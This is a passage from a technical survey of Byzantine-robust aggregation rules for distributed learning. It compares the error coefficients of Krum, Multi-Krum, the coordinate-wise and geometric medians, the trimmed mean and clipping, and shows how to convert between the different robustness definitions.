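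The bucketing proof for Krum holds for Byzantine shares up to just under one quarter, and the proofs for the medians hold up to just under one half. At n = 17 and f = 4, Krum therefore gets groups of one, so bucketing only reorders the clients. The medians get eight groups of two and one group of one, giving nine averages, four of which may be Byzantine. The coordinate-wise median's κ* is 4 for four Byzantine inputs out of nine, compared with 1.6 for four out of seventeen, so halving the expected variance does not make up for the larger share. The trimmed mean loses its advantage, since removing the four largest and four smallest of nine averages leaves only the median.

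The guarantee holds only in expectation because an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the spread at all. Take the nine 0s and eight 1s again, in groups of two. The median of the nine averages is almost always 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.06. But suppose the client on its own sent 0 and every pair consists of clients that sent the same number. Five of the averages are then 0, the median is 0, and the ratio is 1.6, just as it is without bucketing. The probability of this is

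$$\frac{9}{17}\cdot\binom84\Big/\binom{16}8\approx0.0029,$$

or one in 347. If the same input came up in each of 1,000 rounds of training, we should expect about three such shuffles.

Allouah and colleagues point out that, for any grouping, there is an input in which the vectors within each group are identical, so averaging them changes nothing. Since κ has to cover every input, no fixed grouping can guarantee a reduction. The reduction expected from random shuffling also depends on attackers choosing their vectors without knowing the shuffle. Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids both problems because it chooses its groups based on the vectors themselves.

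Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, require only that a rule's expected squared error be proportional to the Byzantine share. They accept the trimmed mean as it is, but accept Krum and the two medians only after bucketing.

### Clipping

A server can also keep every vector but limit each one's influence. Centred clipping starts from a guess v at the honest mean, shortens each difference $x_i-v$ to at most a chosen length τ, and adds the average of the shortened differences to v. With a fixed τ, this rule has no finite κ, as *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows with an example. If thirteen honest clients send 0, four malicious ones send τ/2 and the server starts at 0, no difference is long enough to be shortened. The rule then outputs the plain average, 2τ/17, although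 the honest clients agree on 0, and repeating the step gives the same result.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* proves a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) for a related rule based on the Huber estimator, which treats nearby vectors like an average and distant ones like a geometric median. The coefficient is of order f/n, but the guarantee holds only if fewer than one third of the clients are Byzantine. The paper presents the rule as better than existing ones. At n = 17 and f = 4, its coefficient is 1.6, which is well below the 3.85 published for the trimmed mean but above the trimmed mean's exact value of 0.44. The paper also states that the coefficient is at most three times the floor for n > 4f, but this bound requires n ≥ 5f. At n = 17 and f = 4, the coefficient is 3.6 times the floor.

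### A better order can mean a larger error

| n | f | Trimmed mean, exact | Multi-Krum, m = n − f, proved range | Both medians, exact | Krum, proved range | Krum after mixing, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 to 0.006 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 5.83 | 0.056 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.27 to 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.28 to 6.22 | 3.70 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 to 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.57 to 6.73 | 8.45 |
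| 17 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.78 to 3.49 | 1.60 | 2.49 to 8.42 | 23.8 |

With one attacker among 1,001 clients, Multi-Krum's coefficient is more than 100 times smaller than the medians'. The ranking is therefore determined by how each rule's coefficient scales with f/n, and constant factors of four or eight hardly matter.

With seventeen clients, Multi-Krum's κ* is below the medians' at f = 2, though the proved margin is tiny. At f = 4, Multi-Krum's κ* is at least 1.78 and the medians' is 1.6, so Multi-Krum has the larger worst-case error despite its better order. For large n, Multi-Krum has the smaller coefficient when less than about 13 per cent of clients are Byzantine, and the medians have the smaller one above about 25 per cent. Between those shares, the bounds do not show which is smaller.

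Mixing before Krum also improves the order of its error, but at n = 17 and f = 4 it raises the proved upper bound on the coefficient from 8.67 to 23.8. Mixing lowers this bound only when f/n is below about 0.098. It could still lower the true coefficient at f = 4, which may be as low as 1.78 with mixing and is at least 2.49 without it.

The effect of mixing is clearer for the medians, because their coefficients without mixing are known exactly. When n is odd, the coefficient is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) without mixing and at most 16f/(n − 2f + 1) with it. Mixing is therefore certain to lower the worst case when n − 1 is greater than 16f, or roughly when fewer than one client in sixteen is Byzantine. At n = 17 and f = 4, it raises the medians' κ* from 1.6 to at least 1.78.

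## Other definitions of robustness and how to convert between them

Every coefficient so far multiplies the honest variance to bound a squared distance. Other papers measure error differently, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two rules. For example, the trimmed mean is exactly optimal when κ measures the error, but its error does not have the best possible order when measured against the largest distance between two honest vectors.

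| Definition | Quantity bounded | Measured against | Honest vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (f, κ)-robustness | squared distance to the honest mean | honest variance | any |
| (α, f)-Byzantine resilience | direction of the rule's average output | true gradient and its noise | independent random draws |
| (f, λ)-resilient averaging | distance to the honest mean | largest distance between two honest vectors | any |
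| Largest honest deviation | distance to the honest mean | largest distance from an honest vector to the honest mean | any |
| (δmax, c)-agnostic robustness | expected squared distance to the honest mean | f/n times the largest expected squared distance between two honest vectors | random |
| (f, ξ)-robust averaging | squared distance to the honest mean | honest variance in the direction where it is largest | any |

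The Byzantine vectors are worst-case in every row.

### The 2017 definition and Krum's factor η

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the honest vectors are independent random draws from one distribution. Its mean g is the true gradient, and the expected squared distance of a draw from g is dσ², where d is the number of coordinates. They call a rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if

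$$\langle \mathbb E F,\,g\rangle\;\ge\;(1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2\;>\;0 .$$

The left side is the scalar product of the rule's average output and the true gradient. When it is positive, a small enough step against the average output lowers the loss. The definition also requires bounds on the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length, in terms of the moments of an honest vector, so that rare huge outputs cannot undo the progress.

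For Krum, they proved this property with sin α = η√d σ/‖g‖, provided that n > 2f + 2, that this ratio is below 1, and that

$$\eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)} .$$

At n = 17 and f = 4, the fraction is 33.7 and η is 9.67, so the guarantee holds only if the true gradient is more than 9.67 times as long as the noise √d σ. As n increases, η grows in proportion to n if f is a fixed fraction of n, because of the f² term, and like √n if f is constant.

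A finite κ gives a guarantee of the same kind. The honest mean equals g on average, so the bias of the rule's output is at most its typical distance from the honest mean:

$$\|\mathbb E F-g\|^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\|F-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\,\frac{n-f-1}{n-f}\,d\sigma^2 .$$

The last factor appears because the honest variance is measured around the honest mean, not g. The moment condition also holds, since the output is at most 1 + √κ times as long as the longest honest vector. Bareilles and colleagues credit the 2023 paper that introduced κ with the implication from κ to (α, f)-resilience.

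For the version of Krum with n − f − 2 neighbours, which is the version in the 2017 proof, κ is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f − 1). Substituting this replaces η by

$$\sqrt{\frac{6(n-f-1)}{n-2f-1}},$$

which is exactly 3 at n = 17 and f = 4.

| n | f | η from the 2017 proof | η from κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4 | 9.67 | 3.00 |
| 170 | 40 | 71.2 | 2.95 |
| 1,700 | 400 | 683 | 2.94 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 44.8 | 2.45 |

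Both columns have the same rule, attackers and honest distribution, so the growth came from the analysis and not from Krum. It enters the 2017 proof in two places. The proof bounds the error separately for each client that Krum might select and adds the bounds, although Krum selects only one client. It also bounds the distance from an honest client to one far-away honest client by the sum of the distances to all the others. The proof for κ avoids both sums by comparing the selected client's score with the average honest score. The resulting bound answers the question of how large η is, which Blanchard and colleagues had listed as open.

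The difference matters in practice because clients reduce their noise by averaging gradients over more examples, and the number of examples needed grows with η². The smaller η requires about a tenth as many examples per client at n = 17 and f = 4, and about 1/54,000 as many at n = 1,700 and f = 400.

The guarantee cannot hold all the way to a minimum, whatever the value of η. The 2017 convergence theorem assumes that the noise is small relative to the gradient at every model, so the noise would have to vanish wherever the gradient does. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* argues that real gradients often violate this assumption. Blanchard and colleagues interpret their theorem to mean that training reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η√d σ.

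The conversion does not work in the other direction. Suppose a server runs Krum and doubles the result. This doubles the scalar product with g and keeps the moments bounded, so the doubled rule is still (α, f)-resilient. But if all honest clients send the same non-zero vector, the rule outputs twice that vector, and no finite κ satisfies the definition.

Two papers from 2018 changed the 2017 definition. One of them, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, allows the corrupted values to be in different clients in different coordinates, and proves that Krum is not robust in this setting. With seventeen clients and four corrupted values per coordinate, five coordinates are enough for every client to have at least one corrupted value. Krum outputs one client's vector, so its output must then contain a corrupted value. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean keep their κ in each coordinate,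 because each coordinate still has thirteen uncorrupted values.

*Phocas* (2018) bounds the expected squared distance between the output and the true gradient by Δ. Converting κ into Δ means adding the honest mean's sampling error, √(dσ²/(n − f)), to the distance bound given by κ, then squaring the sum. For the 2017 version of Krum at n = 17 and f = 4, this gives Δ = (3.00 + 0.28)²dσ², or 10.7dσ².

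### Measuring against the largest honest distance

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, in the 2022 paper on resilient averaging of momentums, dropped the assumption of a common distribution. They call a rule (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for every input and every set S of n − f clients,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|\;\le\;\lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\| .$$

This definition compares the error with the honest diameter, the largest distance between any two honest vectors. It is deterministic and uses unsquared distances, and the only average in it is the honest mean.

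Allouah and colleagues convert κ into λ with one identity. The honest variance is half the average squared distance between two honest vectors, if the average includes each vector's zero distance to itself. It is therefore at most half the squared diameter, and

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

For the reverse, take the two honest vectors that are furthest apart. The square of their distance is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from the honest mean, and that sum is at most n − f times the honest variance. This gives

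$$\kappa\;\le\;2(n-f)\lambda^2 .$$

A single honest outlier shows where the factor n comes from. If twelve honest clients send 0 and one sends 1, the diameter is 1 and the variance is 12/169, or 0.071. If 1,299 honest clients send 0 and one sends 1, the diameter is also 1 but the variance is only 0.00077. An error of a tenth of the diameter is therefore 0.38 standard deviations in the smaller group and 3.6 in the larger one. Two outliers on opposite sides of the rest, and equally far from them, make the ratio of squared diameter to variance exactly 2(n − f), so the conversion cannot be improved in general.

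An attacker can exploit this gap. Minimum diameter averaging, or MDA, searches all groups of n − f vectors for the one with the smallest diameter and outputs its average. The 2022 paper proves λ = 2f/(n − f) for MDA, twice the lowest value any rule can have. Suppose that one honest client sends −1, nine send 0 and three send a number just below 0, while the four attackers send a number just below 1. With suitable spacing, the group with the smallest diameter consists of the nine 0s and the four attackers. MDA outputs about 4/13 when the honest mean is about −1/13. The error is 5/13 of the honest diameter, within the guarantee of 8/13, but the squared error is 2.08 times the honest variance. For general n and f, this unpublished calculation gives

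$$\kappa^*(\mathrm{MDA})\;\ge\;\frac{(f+1)^2}{n-f-1}.$$

At n = 1,700 and f = 400, the bound is 124. MDA has the best order under λ, but its κ* grows with n when the share of attackers stays fixed.

The trimmed mean has the opposite problem. Converting its exact κ of f/(n − 2f) gives a λ of order √(f/n), while the floor for λ is f/(n − f). An example with thirteen honest clients and four attackers shows that the conversion is close to tight. Suppose each honest client sends a vector with thirteen coordinates, four of them 1 and the rest 0. The 1s can be arranged so that every coordinate is 1 for exactly four clients and any two clients share exactly one 1. If the attackers send only 0s, the trimmed mean is 0 and misses the honest mean by √(16/13). Any two honest vectors are √6 apart, so the ratio of the error to this distance is 0.45, which is close to the 0.47 obtained from κ and well above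 the floor of 0.31.

The same conversion improves most of the coefficients published in 2022. The values below are for n = 17, f = 4 and vectors with at least 52 coordinates.

| Rule | κ, best known | λ proved in 2022 | λ = √(κ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 2.22 | 0.47 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.60 | 4.71 | 0.89 |
| Geometric median | 1.60 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| Krum, later count | 8.42 | 2.20 | 2.05 |

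The 2022 coefficients for the two coordinate-wise rules grow with the dimension until they reach a limit that depends on n. For the coordinate-wise median this limit is n/√(n − f), which grows with the number of clients. Allouah and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that κ removes this growth, so the growth was another artifact of the analysis. Converting in the other direction, from a 2022 coefficient to κ, loosens the bound. For Krum it gives 126, fifteen times the bound proved directly.

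Some papers, including the one by Dong and colleagues on online learning, use the largest distance from an honest vector to the honest mean. If β is the coefficient, the definition is

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|\;\le\;\beta\max_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\| .$$

The largest deviation is between half the diameter and the full diameter, so λ converts to β = 2λ, and β converts to λ = β. Neither conversion depends on n. κ converts to β = √κ, which at n = 17 and f = 4 is 2.90 for Krum and 1.26 for either median. Converting β back to κ gives κ ≤ (n − f − 1)β², and the single-outlier example again shows that this factor is unavoidable.

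### Expected error and the constant c

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced the (δmax, c)-agnostic robust aggregator in 2022 to cover rules that involve chance, such as bucketing. Let ρ² be a bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors. The rule has to satisfy

$$\mathbb E\|F(X_1,\dots,X_n)-\bar X_S\|^2\;\le\;c\,\frac fn\,\rho^2$$

whenever f/n is at most δmax, a limit below one half. "Agnostic" means that the rule does not need to know ρ. The error is squared and averaged over the randomness in the honest vectors and in the rule, but ρ² has to cover the worst pair of honest clients.

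The same identity as before converts κ into c. The expected honest variance is at most ρ²/2, so the expected squared error is at most κρ²/2, and setting this equal to c(f/n)ρ² gives

$$c=\frac{\kappa n}{2f}.$$

The factor n/f appears because the definition of c already factors out f/n, the best possible order. An "order one" coefficient in a paper is therefore optimal if it is c, but not if it is κ. Krum's κ stays near a constant as attackers become rarer, so its c grows like n/f. At n = 17 and f = 4, the formula gives c = 17.9 for Krum, 3.4 for the medians and 0.94 for the trimmed mean. With one attacker among 1,001 clients, it gives about 2,920 for Krum, and since Krum's κ* is at least 1, no proof can give a c below 500.

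For a rule that ignores the order of the clients, converting c back into κ costs almost nothing. Take any fixed set of honest vectors and deal them to the honest clients at random. The output stays the same, but every pair of honest clients now has the same expected squared distance, which is the average over all pairs. Since this average is 2(n − f)/(n − f − 1) times the honest variance,

$$\kappa\;\le\;\frac{2cf}{n}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-f-1}.$$

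A single outlier is no longer a problem, because each client has only a small chance of being the outlier. This argument requires ρ² to bound an expectation over dependent random vectors, which the definition allows. If the honest vectors are fixed, ρ is at least their diameter, and the reverse conversion loses a factor of order n, as it did for λ.

The older proofs under these definitions also hold for fewer attackers, so their constants, even when small, don't bound the error beyond those limits. The 2022 proof for Krum required n > 4f, which allows at most four attackers among seventeen clients, whereas Krum's κ is finite for up to eight. According to the 2022 paper on resilient averaging, the 2021 guarantee for centred clipping held only when fewer than one client in 9.7 was Byzantine, which allows a single attacker among seventeen clients.

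### Near-optimal under one definition or the other

*Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2024) presents one rule designed for λ and another for κ. Both group each received vector with its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and output the average of the group with the smallest spread. CenterwO measures spread as the largest distance from the central vector to any other in the group, and MeanwO as the sum of the squared distances.

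MeanwO is the later version of Krum, except that it outputs the average of the winner's neighbourhood instead of the winner. This averaging changes the order of the error. The paper proves κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² for MeanwO, which has order f/n and equals the bound published for the trimmed mean. For CenterwO it proves λ = (2√2 + 1)f/(n − f), which is within a factor of 3.8 of the floor. MDA has a smaller coefficient but needs an exponential-time search, whereas the running time of CenterwO grows as n²d.

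| n = 17, f = 4 | λ | κ |
|---|---|---|
| CenterwO, proved | 1.18 | 21.8 |
| MeanwO, proved | 1.39 | 3.85 |
| Floor for any rule | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The κ proved for CenterwO is (8f² + 2f)(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which grows with n when f/n is fixed. One remark in the paper describes CenterwO's κ as near-optimal, but the theorem supports this only for MeanwO.

Yi and colleagues also state that CenterwO has a c of order f/n, better than the constant that other rules achieve, but this fails for random inputs. By the reverse conversion, κ would have order (f/n)², which is below the floor when f/n is small. For example, suppose that one of 1,000 honest clients, chosen at random, sends 1 while the rest and a single attacker send 0. CenterwO outputs 0 and the honest mean is 0.001, so the squared error is 10⁻⁶. Two given honest clients differ with probability 0.002, so ρ² is 0.002 and the squared error is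 0.0005ρ². The stated bound is only 0.0000073ρ². For fixed honest vectors, ρ is at least the diameter, so the λ proved for CenterwO does give a c of order f/n. But when δmax equals f/n, this c is twice the stated one.

The two floors do not conflict, though, and one rule can come close to both. Write $D_T$ for the diameter of a group T of n − f vectors and $V_T$ for its variance, and let

$$r_T=\min\left\{\frac{f}{n-f}\,D_T,\ \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}\,V_T}\right\}.$$

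The rule outputs the average of the group with the smallest $r_T$. To bound its error, let p be the average of the vectors that T shares with the honest group S. Removing at most f vectors from T moves its average by at most $r_T$, whichever of the two terms is smaller, so the average of T is within $r_T$ of p. In the same way, the honest mean is within $r_S$ of p. Since $r_T\le r_S$, the error is at most $2r_S$, and therefore

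$$\lambda\le\frac{2f}{n-f}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\kappa\le\frac{4f}{n-2f}.$$

At n = 17 and f = 4, these are 0.62 and 1.78. The rule is unpublished and has to search every group (2,380 in this case), so it shows only that, in principle, a server does not have to choose between the definitions.

The last definition in the opening table, (f, ξ)-robust averaging, comes from another 2023 paper by Allouah and co-authors, and Yi and colleagues also use it. It divides the squared error by the honest variance in the direction where that variance is largest. The total variance is at least this large and at most min(n − f, d) times as large. A rule with coefficient ξ therefore has κ ≤ ξ, but the reverse conversion multiplies κ by up to min(n − f, d). For a neural network, this again means a factor of n − f, or 13 in the running example.

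### Who first proved Multi-Krum robust

In 2019, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues announced in *AGGREGATHOR* a proof that Multi-Krum is resilient for n ≥ 2f + 3 and any m up to n − f − 2. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues presented what they called the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Both papers average the m lowest scorers, so the rule does not explain the difference between their claims.

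The 2019 result is weak Byzantine resilience, meaning that training with unbiased random gradients converges to a region where the loss is nearly flat. The 2017 paper proved (α, f)-resilience only for the slower Multi-Krum that reruns Krum, and it required n − m > 2f + 2. At n = 17 and f = 4, the server could therefore average at most six vectors, whereas the 2019 condition allows eleven. Neither result bounds the error on a fixed input in terms of the honest variance, and (α, f)-resilience does not imply such a bound, as the doubled Krum shows.

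The word "first" is still too strong, because the 2022 paper on resilient averaging had already shown that a version of Multi-Krum has a finite λ. The reverse conversion gives that version a finite κ too, which is all that Bareilles and colleagues require for a rule to count as robust. But a κ obtained this way grows with n, and nobody seems to have written it down. The 2026 paper contributes an explicit κ that stays bounded as n grows with f/n fixed below one half.

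*AGGREGATHOR* also considers strong resilience, which additionally requires each coordinate of the output to be within 1/√d of the same coordinate of some honest gradient. It claims this property for Bulyan, a rule that applies Multi-Krum and then averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so with 17 clients it can withstand at most three malicious ones. The 1/√d limit does not scale with the honest vectors, so strong resilience neither implies a finite κ nor follows from one.

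### When f is an estimate

All these conversions assume that f means the same thing in both definitions, but the server's chosen f can differ from b, the true number of attackers. If b is smaller than f, a κ proved for f remains valid, as Chen, Zhang and Huang showed. The n − b honest clients form a collection of overlapping groups of n − f clients. The mean of all the honest clients is the average of the groups' means, and their variance is at least the average of the groups' variances, so the guarantee for each group carries over to all the honest clients with the same κ.

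The cost of setting f too high depends on the definition. With seventeen clients and four attackers, raising f from 4 to 8 multiplies the floor on κ, f/(n − b − f), by 3.6. The corresponding floor on λ, from the same input of zeros and ones, is f/(n − b), which only doubles, from 0.31 to 0.62. The 2017 factor η is even more sensitive: raising f from 4 to 7, the highest value its proof allows, raises η from 9.67 to 31.8. (A remark by Chen, Zhang and Huang gives the floor on κ with no attackers as f/(n − 2f), but their formula and table give f/(n − f).)

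The constant c needs the most care, because f appears in its definition. Allouah and colleagues point out that the original definition uses an upper bound on the Byzantine fraction, whereas their restatement uses the actual fraction. Suppose a server with 1,001 clients sets f = 250 but only one client is malicious. Then κ is at least 1/3. For the same error, this corresponds to a c of about 0.67 if the definition uses the server's fraction (250/1,001), but at least 166 if it uses the actual fraction (1/1,001).

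If b exceeds f, the aggregation rule has no guarantee, and training can diverge. Chen, Zhang and Huang construct loss functions for which both the honest gradient and the honest loss grow without limit, whatever the starting model and the fixed learning rate. Overestimating b reduces accuracy by a bounded amount as long as b + f stays below n, so when b is uncertain, f should be set too high rather than too low, but by as little as possible.

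For b ≤ f, they prove that the average squared gradient after many rounds can be as large as fG²/(n − b − f). Their upper bound is 90κG². With the κ they prove for Krum after mixing, 84f/(n − b − f), the upper bound has the same order as the lower bound but is 7,560 times as large. With the trimmed mean's exact κ, the factor is 90.

### Checking two published orders against each other

Before concluding that one rule's error has a better order than another's, a reader should check the following.

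1. Whether both papers square the error. An unsquared √(f/n) and a squared f/n are the same order.
2. What each paper divides by. Moving from κ to λ or β costs no factor of n, but moving back can cost one.
3. Whether the coefficient already leaves out f/n. A constant c corresponds to a κ of order f/n.
4. Whether the honest vectors are fixed or random. With random vectors, it matters whether a bound applies to the expected distance for each pair or to the largest distance that actually occurs.
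5. Whether f is the server's setting or the true number of attackers, and which values of f/n the proof covers.
6. Whether a lower bound matches the upper bound. If it does not, a growing coefficient may reflect the proof, as η did for Krum.

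## Random updates, high dimension and measured accuracy

Krum and the medians have an error of order one when the honest clients split into two nearly equal groups and the attackers give one group the majority. Real clients compute gradients on random samples of data, so their vectors may rarely split that way. If the honest vectors are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, the squared error of both medians is of order (f/n)². This can be smaller than the lower bound of f/(n − 2f), because that bound applies only to the worst input. The ranking of the rules also changes. As before, estimates without a named source are unpublished and unrefereed.

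### Gaussian numbers on a line

Suppose a very large number of clients each send one number, one tenth of the clients are Byzantine, and the honest numbers follow a Gaussian distribution. Raising an input never lowers the median, so the attackers do the most damage by all sending huge numbers. The half of all numbers that lie below the median are then all honest, so 0.5/0.9, or 55.6 per cent, of the honest numbers lie below it. This puts the median 0.14 standard deviations above the honest mean. The squared error is 0.02 times the honest variance, compared with 1.25 times for the worst possible honest distribution and the same share of attackers.

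In general, the attackers move the median from the middle of the honest numbers to the point with a share of 1/2 + f/(2(n − f)) below it. Near its centre, a Gaussian distribution has a density of 1/√(2π) per standard deviation, so the median moves by about

$$\sqrt{2\pi}\cdot\frac{f}{2(n-f)}=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{f}{n-f}$$

standard deviations, and its squared error is of order (f/n)². This treats the density as constant over a short distance, which is accurate to within one per cent when a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. It also ignores chance differences between the median and the mean of the honest numbers, which add roughly 0.6/n to the squared error. With seventeen clients and four attackers, chance matters more. The median is then the ninth smallest of thirteen honest numbers, and its squared error averages 0.21 times the honest variance, compared with 1.6 in the worst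 case.

The trimmed mean does worse than the median here. It drops the attackers' numbers along with the lowest ninth of the honest ones, and the average of the rest is 0.21 standard deviations above the honest mean. Its squared error is 0.045 times the honest variance, more than twice the median's. For small f/n the squared error is of order (f/n)² log(n/f), with the logarithm appearing because the rule drops the most extreme honest numbers.

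Randomness alone does not lower the order of the error. If each honest client sends 0 or 1 with equal probability, the honest updates again form two groups, and there are easily enough attackers to overcome any lead one group has by chance. The median is then one standard deviation from the mean. If each honest client sends 1 with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise, attackers who send 0 give the trimmed mean a ratio of about 0.125, which is the floor. Gaussian updates are safer for the median because they are densest near their mean. The attackers can move the median past at most f/2 honest values, and these are very close together.

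Clients can produce such a distribution by averaging more data. If each honest client tosses the coin 100 times and sends the average, the attackers can only move the median from 0.5 to 0.51. This works only if all the clients draw from the same source. If half of them hold only 0s and the other half only 1s, averaging changes nothing.

### Vectors with many coordinates

Suppose that each honest client sends the true gradient plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates. When d is large, the squared length of every client's noise is close to dσ², and any two clients' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 coordinates, the squared lengths typically vary by 1.4 per cent, and the cosine of the angle between two noise vectors is typically about 0.01. The honest vectors are therefore all about the same distance from their mean, and any two of them are about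 the same distance apart.

On a line, some client usually sends a number close to the mean, which Krum can pick. In high dimension no client does, so the squared error of any single honest vector is about equal to the honest variance. Krum has a ratio of 1 even when every client is honest, however many clients there are. Averaging m of n such vectors lowers the ratio to

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

which is 0.02 for Multi-Krum when it averages thirteen of seventeen honest vectors.

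Colluding attackers can make Krum's error larger still. The worst known input for Krum at n = 17 and f = 4, with a ratio of 2.49, consists of honest vectors at equal distances from one another and four identical Byzantine vectors. When d is large, random honest vectors also come close to being at equal distances from one another.

The geometric median does much better. Place the honest mean at the origin, write V for the honest variance, and let all f attackers send vectors very far away in one direction, at right angles to the honest vectors. If the geometric median has moved a distance t in that direction, every honest vector is √(V + t²) away from it. The parts of the honest pulls at right angles to the attack cancel, and each honest client pulls back with a force of t/√(V + t²). The attackers pull with a total force of f, so

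$$(n-f)\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{V+t^2}}=f\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{t^2}{V}=\frac{f^2}{(n-f)^2-f^2}=\frac{f^2}{n(n-2f)}.$$

This ratio is f/n times the floor on κ, or 0.10 at n = 17 and f = 4. Attackers can raise it slightly, to 0.14, by pulling towards one particular honest vector, but this advantage disappears as n grows.

For the coordinate-wise rules, the one-dimensional calculation applies to each coordinate, so their ratios are the same as in one dimension. The table gives each rule's ratio under the most damaging attack considered here, next to its worst-case ratio over all inputs.

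| Rule | One tenth of many clients: Gaussian, large d | Worst case | n = 17, f = 4: Gaussian, large d | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 0.0125 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.020 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 1.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 1.25 | 1.25 to 6.56 | 2.49 | 2.49 to 8.42 |

Krum is last in every column. The trimmed mean has the smallest worst-case error but is behind both medians on Gaussian vectors. These figures hold only if the honest noise is spread fairly evenly over many directions. *SpectralKrum* assumes the opposite, that honest updates stay close to a low-dimensional subspace. If most of the variation is in a few directions, or if clients with similar data form groups, the vectors behave more like numbers on a line and the worst cases become more relevant.

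### Statistical rates

Two early papers studied clients that draw their data from the same source. Both bound the unsquared error in the trained model's parameters, including the error that would remain without attackers. Each of the n clients has s data samples, so there are ns samples in total.

In 2017, Chen and colleagues proved that training with the geometric median of batch averages reaches an error of order

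$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{df}{ns}},\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{ns}}\right\}$$

after a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of ns. The loss has to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The attackers may control different clients in each round. One honest client training alone would have an error of about √(d/s), so the squared error caused by the attackers is f/n times the square of that.

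This factor comes from batching. To keep most batches free of attackers, the server needs more than 2f batches. With k batches, the variance of each batch average is k/n times that of one client. If k exceeds 2f by a fixed proportion, the geometric median's squared error is at most a constant multiple of this variance. The smallest suitable k is proportional to f, which gives a squared error of order f/n.

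Without attackers, the best possible error is √(d/(ns)), so the guarantee is worse by a factor of √f. The paper says that this factor may not be fundamental, and the estimate for high dimension supports that view. With k batches, the attackers add f²/(n(k − 2f)) times one client's variance to the squared error. With 1,000 clients and ten attackers, that multiple is 0.02 for 25 batches and 0.0001 without batching. Batching helps the proof, but in this example it makes the attackers' contribution to the squared error about 200 times larger.

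The 2018 paper *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* obtained a better order for the coordinate-wise rules. Leaving out the dimension and logarithmic factors, its rate for the trimmed mean is

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac1{\sqrt s}+\frac1{\sqrt{ns}} .$$

The paper also shows that no algorithm can do better for strongly convex losses. A client's average of s samples has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√s, so the first term is a fraction f/n of that standard deviation. Its square is of order (f/n)², as in the Gaussian calculation. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of the whole dataset.

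The median's rate has an additional term of 1/s because an average of s samples is only approximately Gaussian. If the samples come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for example, the median of such averages is about 1 − 1/(3s), which is too low by 0.003 with 100 samples per client. This bias is negligible with 17 clients, where the sampling error is about 0.024, but it dominates with 10,000 clients, where the sampling error is only 0.001. The paper therefore calls the median order-optimal only when s is at least of order n. The extra term also covers the coin tosses, since with one toss per client 1/s is 1 and the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful.

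The proof for the median uses this approximation to a Gaussian. According to the paper, even without attackers, earlier techniques could show only that the server's output is as accurate as one honest client's vector. For Krum in high dimension, this limit reflects the rule's actual accuracy, because Krum outputs a single client's vector.

### Why the dimension appears

None of the coefficients κ discussed so far depends on d, yet robust statistics gives the geometric median's error on Gaussian data as order (f/n)√d. Both describe the same error. κ divides the squared error by the total variance, while statisticians usually measure spread by the variance in the direction where it is largest, as (f, ξ)-robust averaging does. This variance is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For independent noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, the total variance is dσ² and the largest eigenvalue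 is only σ². The geometric median's squared error is then

$$\frac{f^2}{n(n-2f)}\,d\sigma^2,$$

and its square root is about (f/n)√d σ when f/n is small.

Measuring spread in this way reveals a weakness that total variance does not. With 10,000 coordinates, an honest vector is about 100σ from the mean, so attackers can be equally far away without standing out by distance. Honest noise is spread across all 10,000 dimensions, but attackers can all shift their vectors in the same direction. If a tenth of the clients do so, they move the plain average by 10σ in a direction where honest vectors vary by only σ. A rule that examines the variance in each direction can detect this, and on Gaussian data the best error is of order (f/n)σ, without the √d factor.

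*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean with the best achievable error. If the only assumption is that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the best achievable error is of order σ√(f/n), but the errors of these two rules are at least of order σ√(df/n). Squaring the second expression and dividing by dσ² gives f/n, the order of the trimmed mean's κ. The coordinate-wise median can do worse than this, as in the coin-toss example, because bounded variance alone doesn't keep a median close to the mean.

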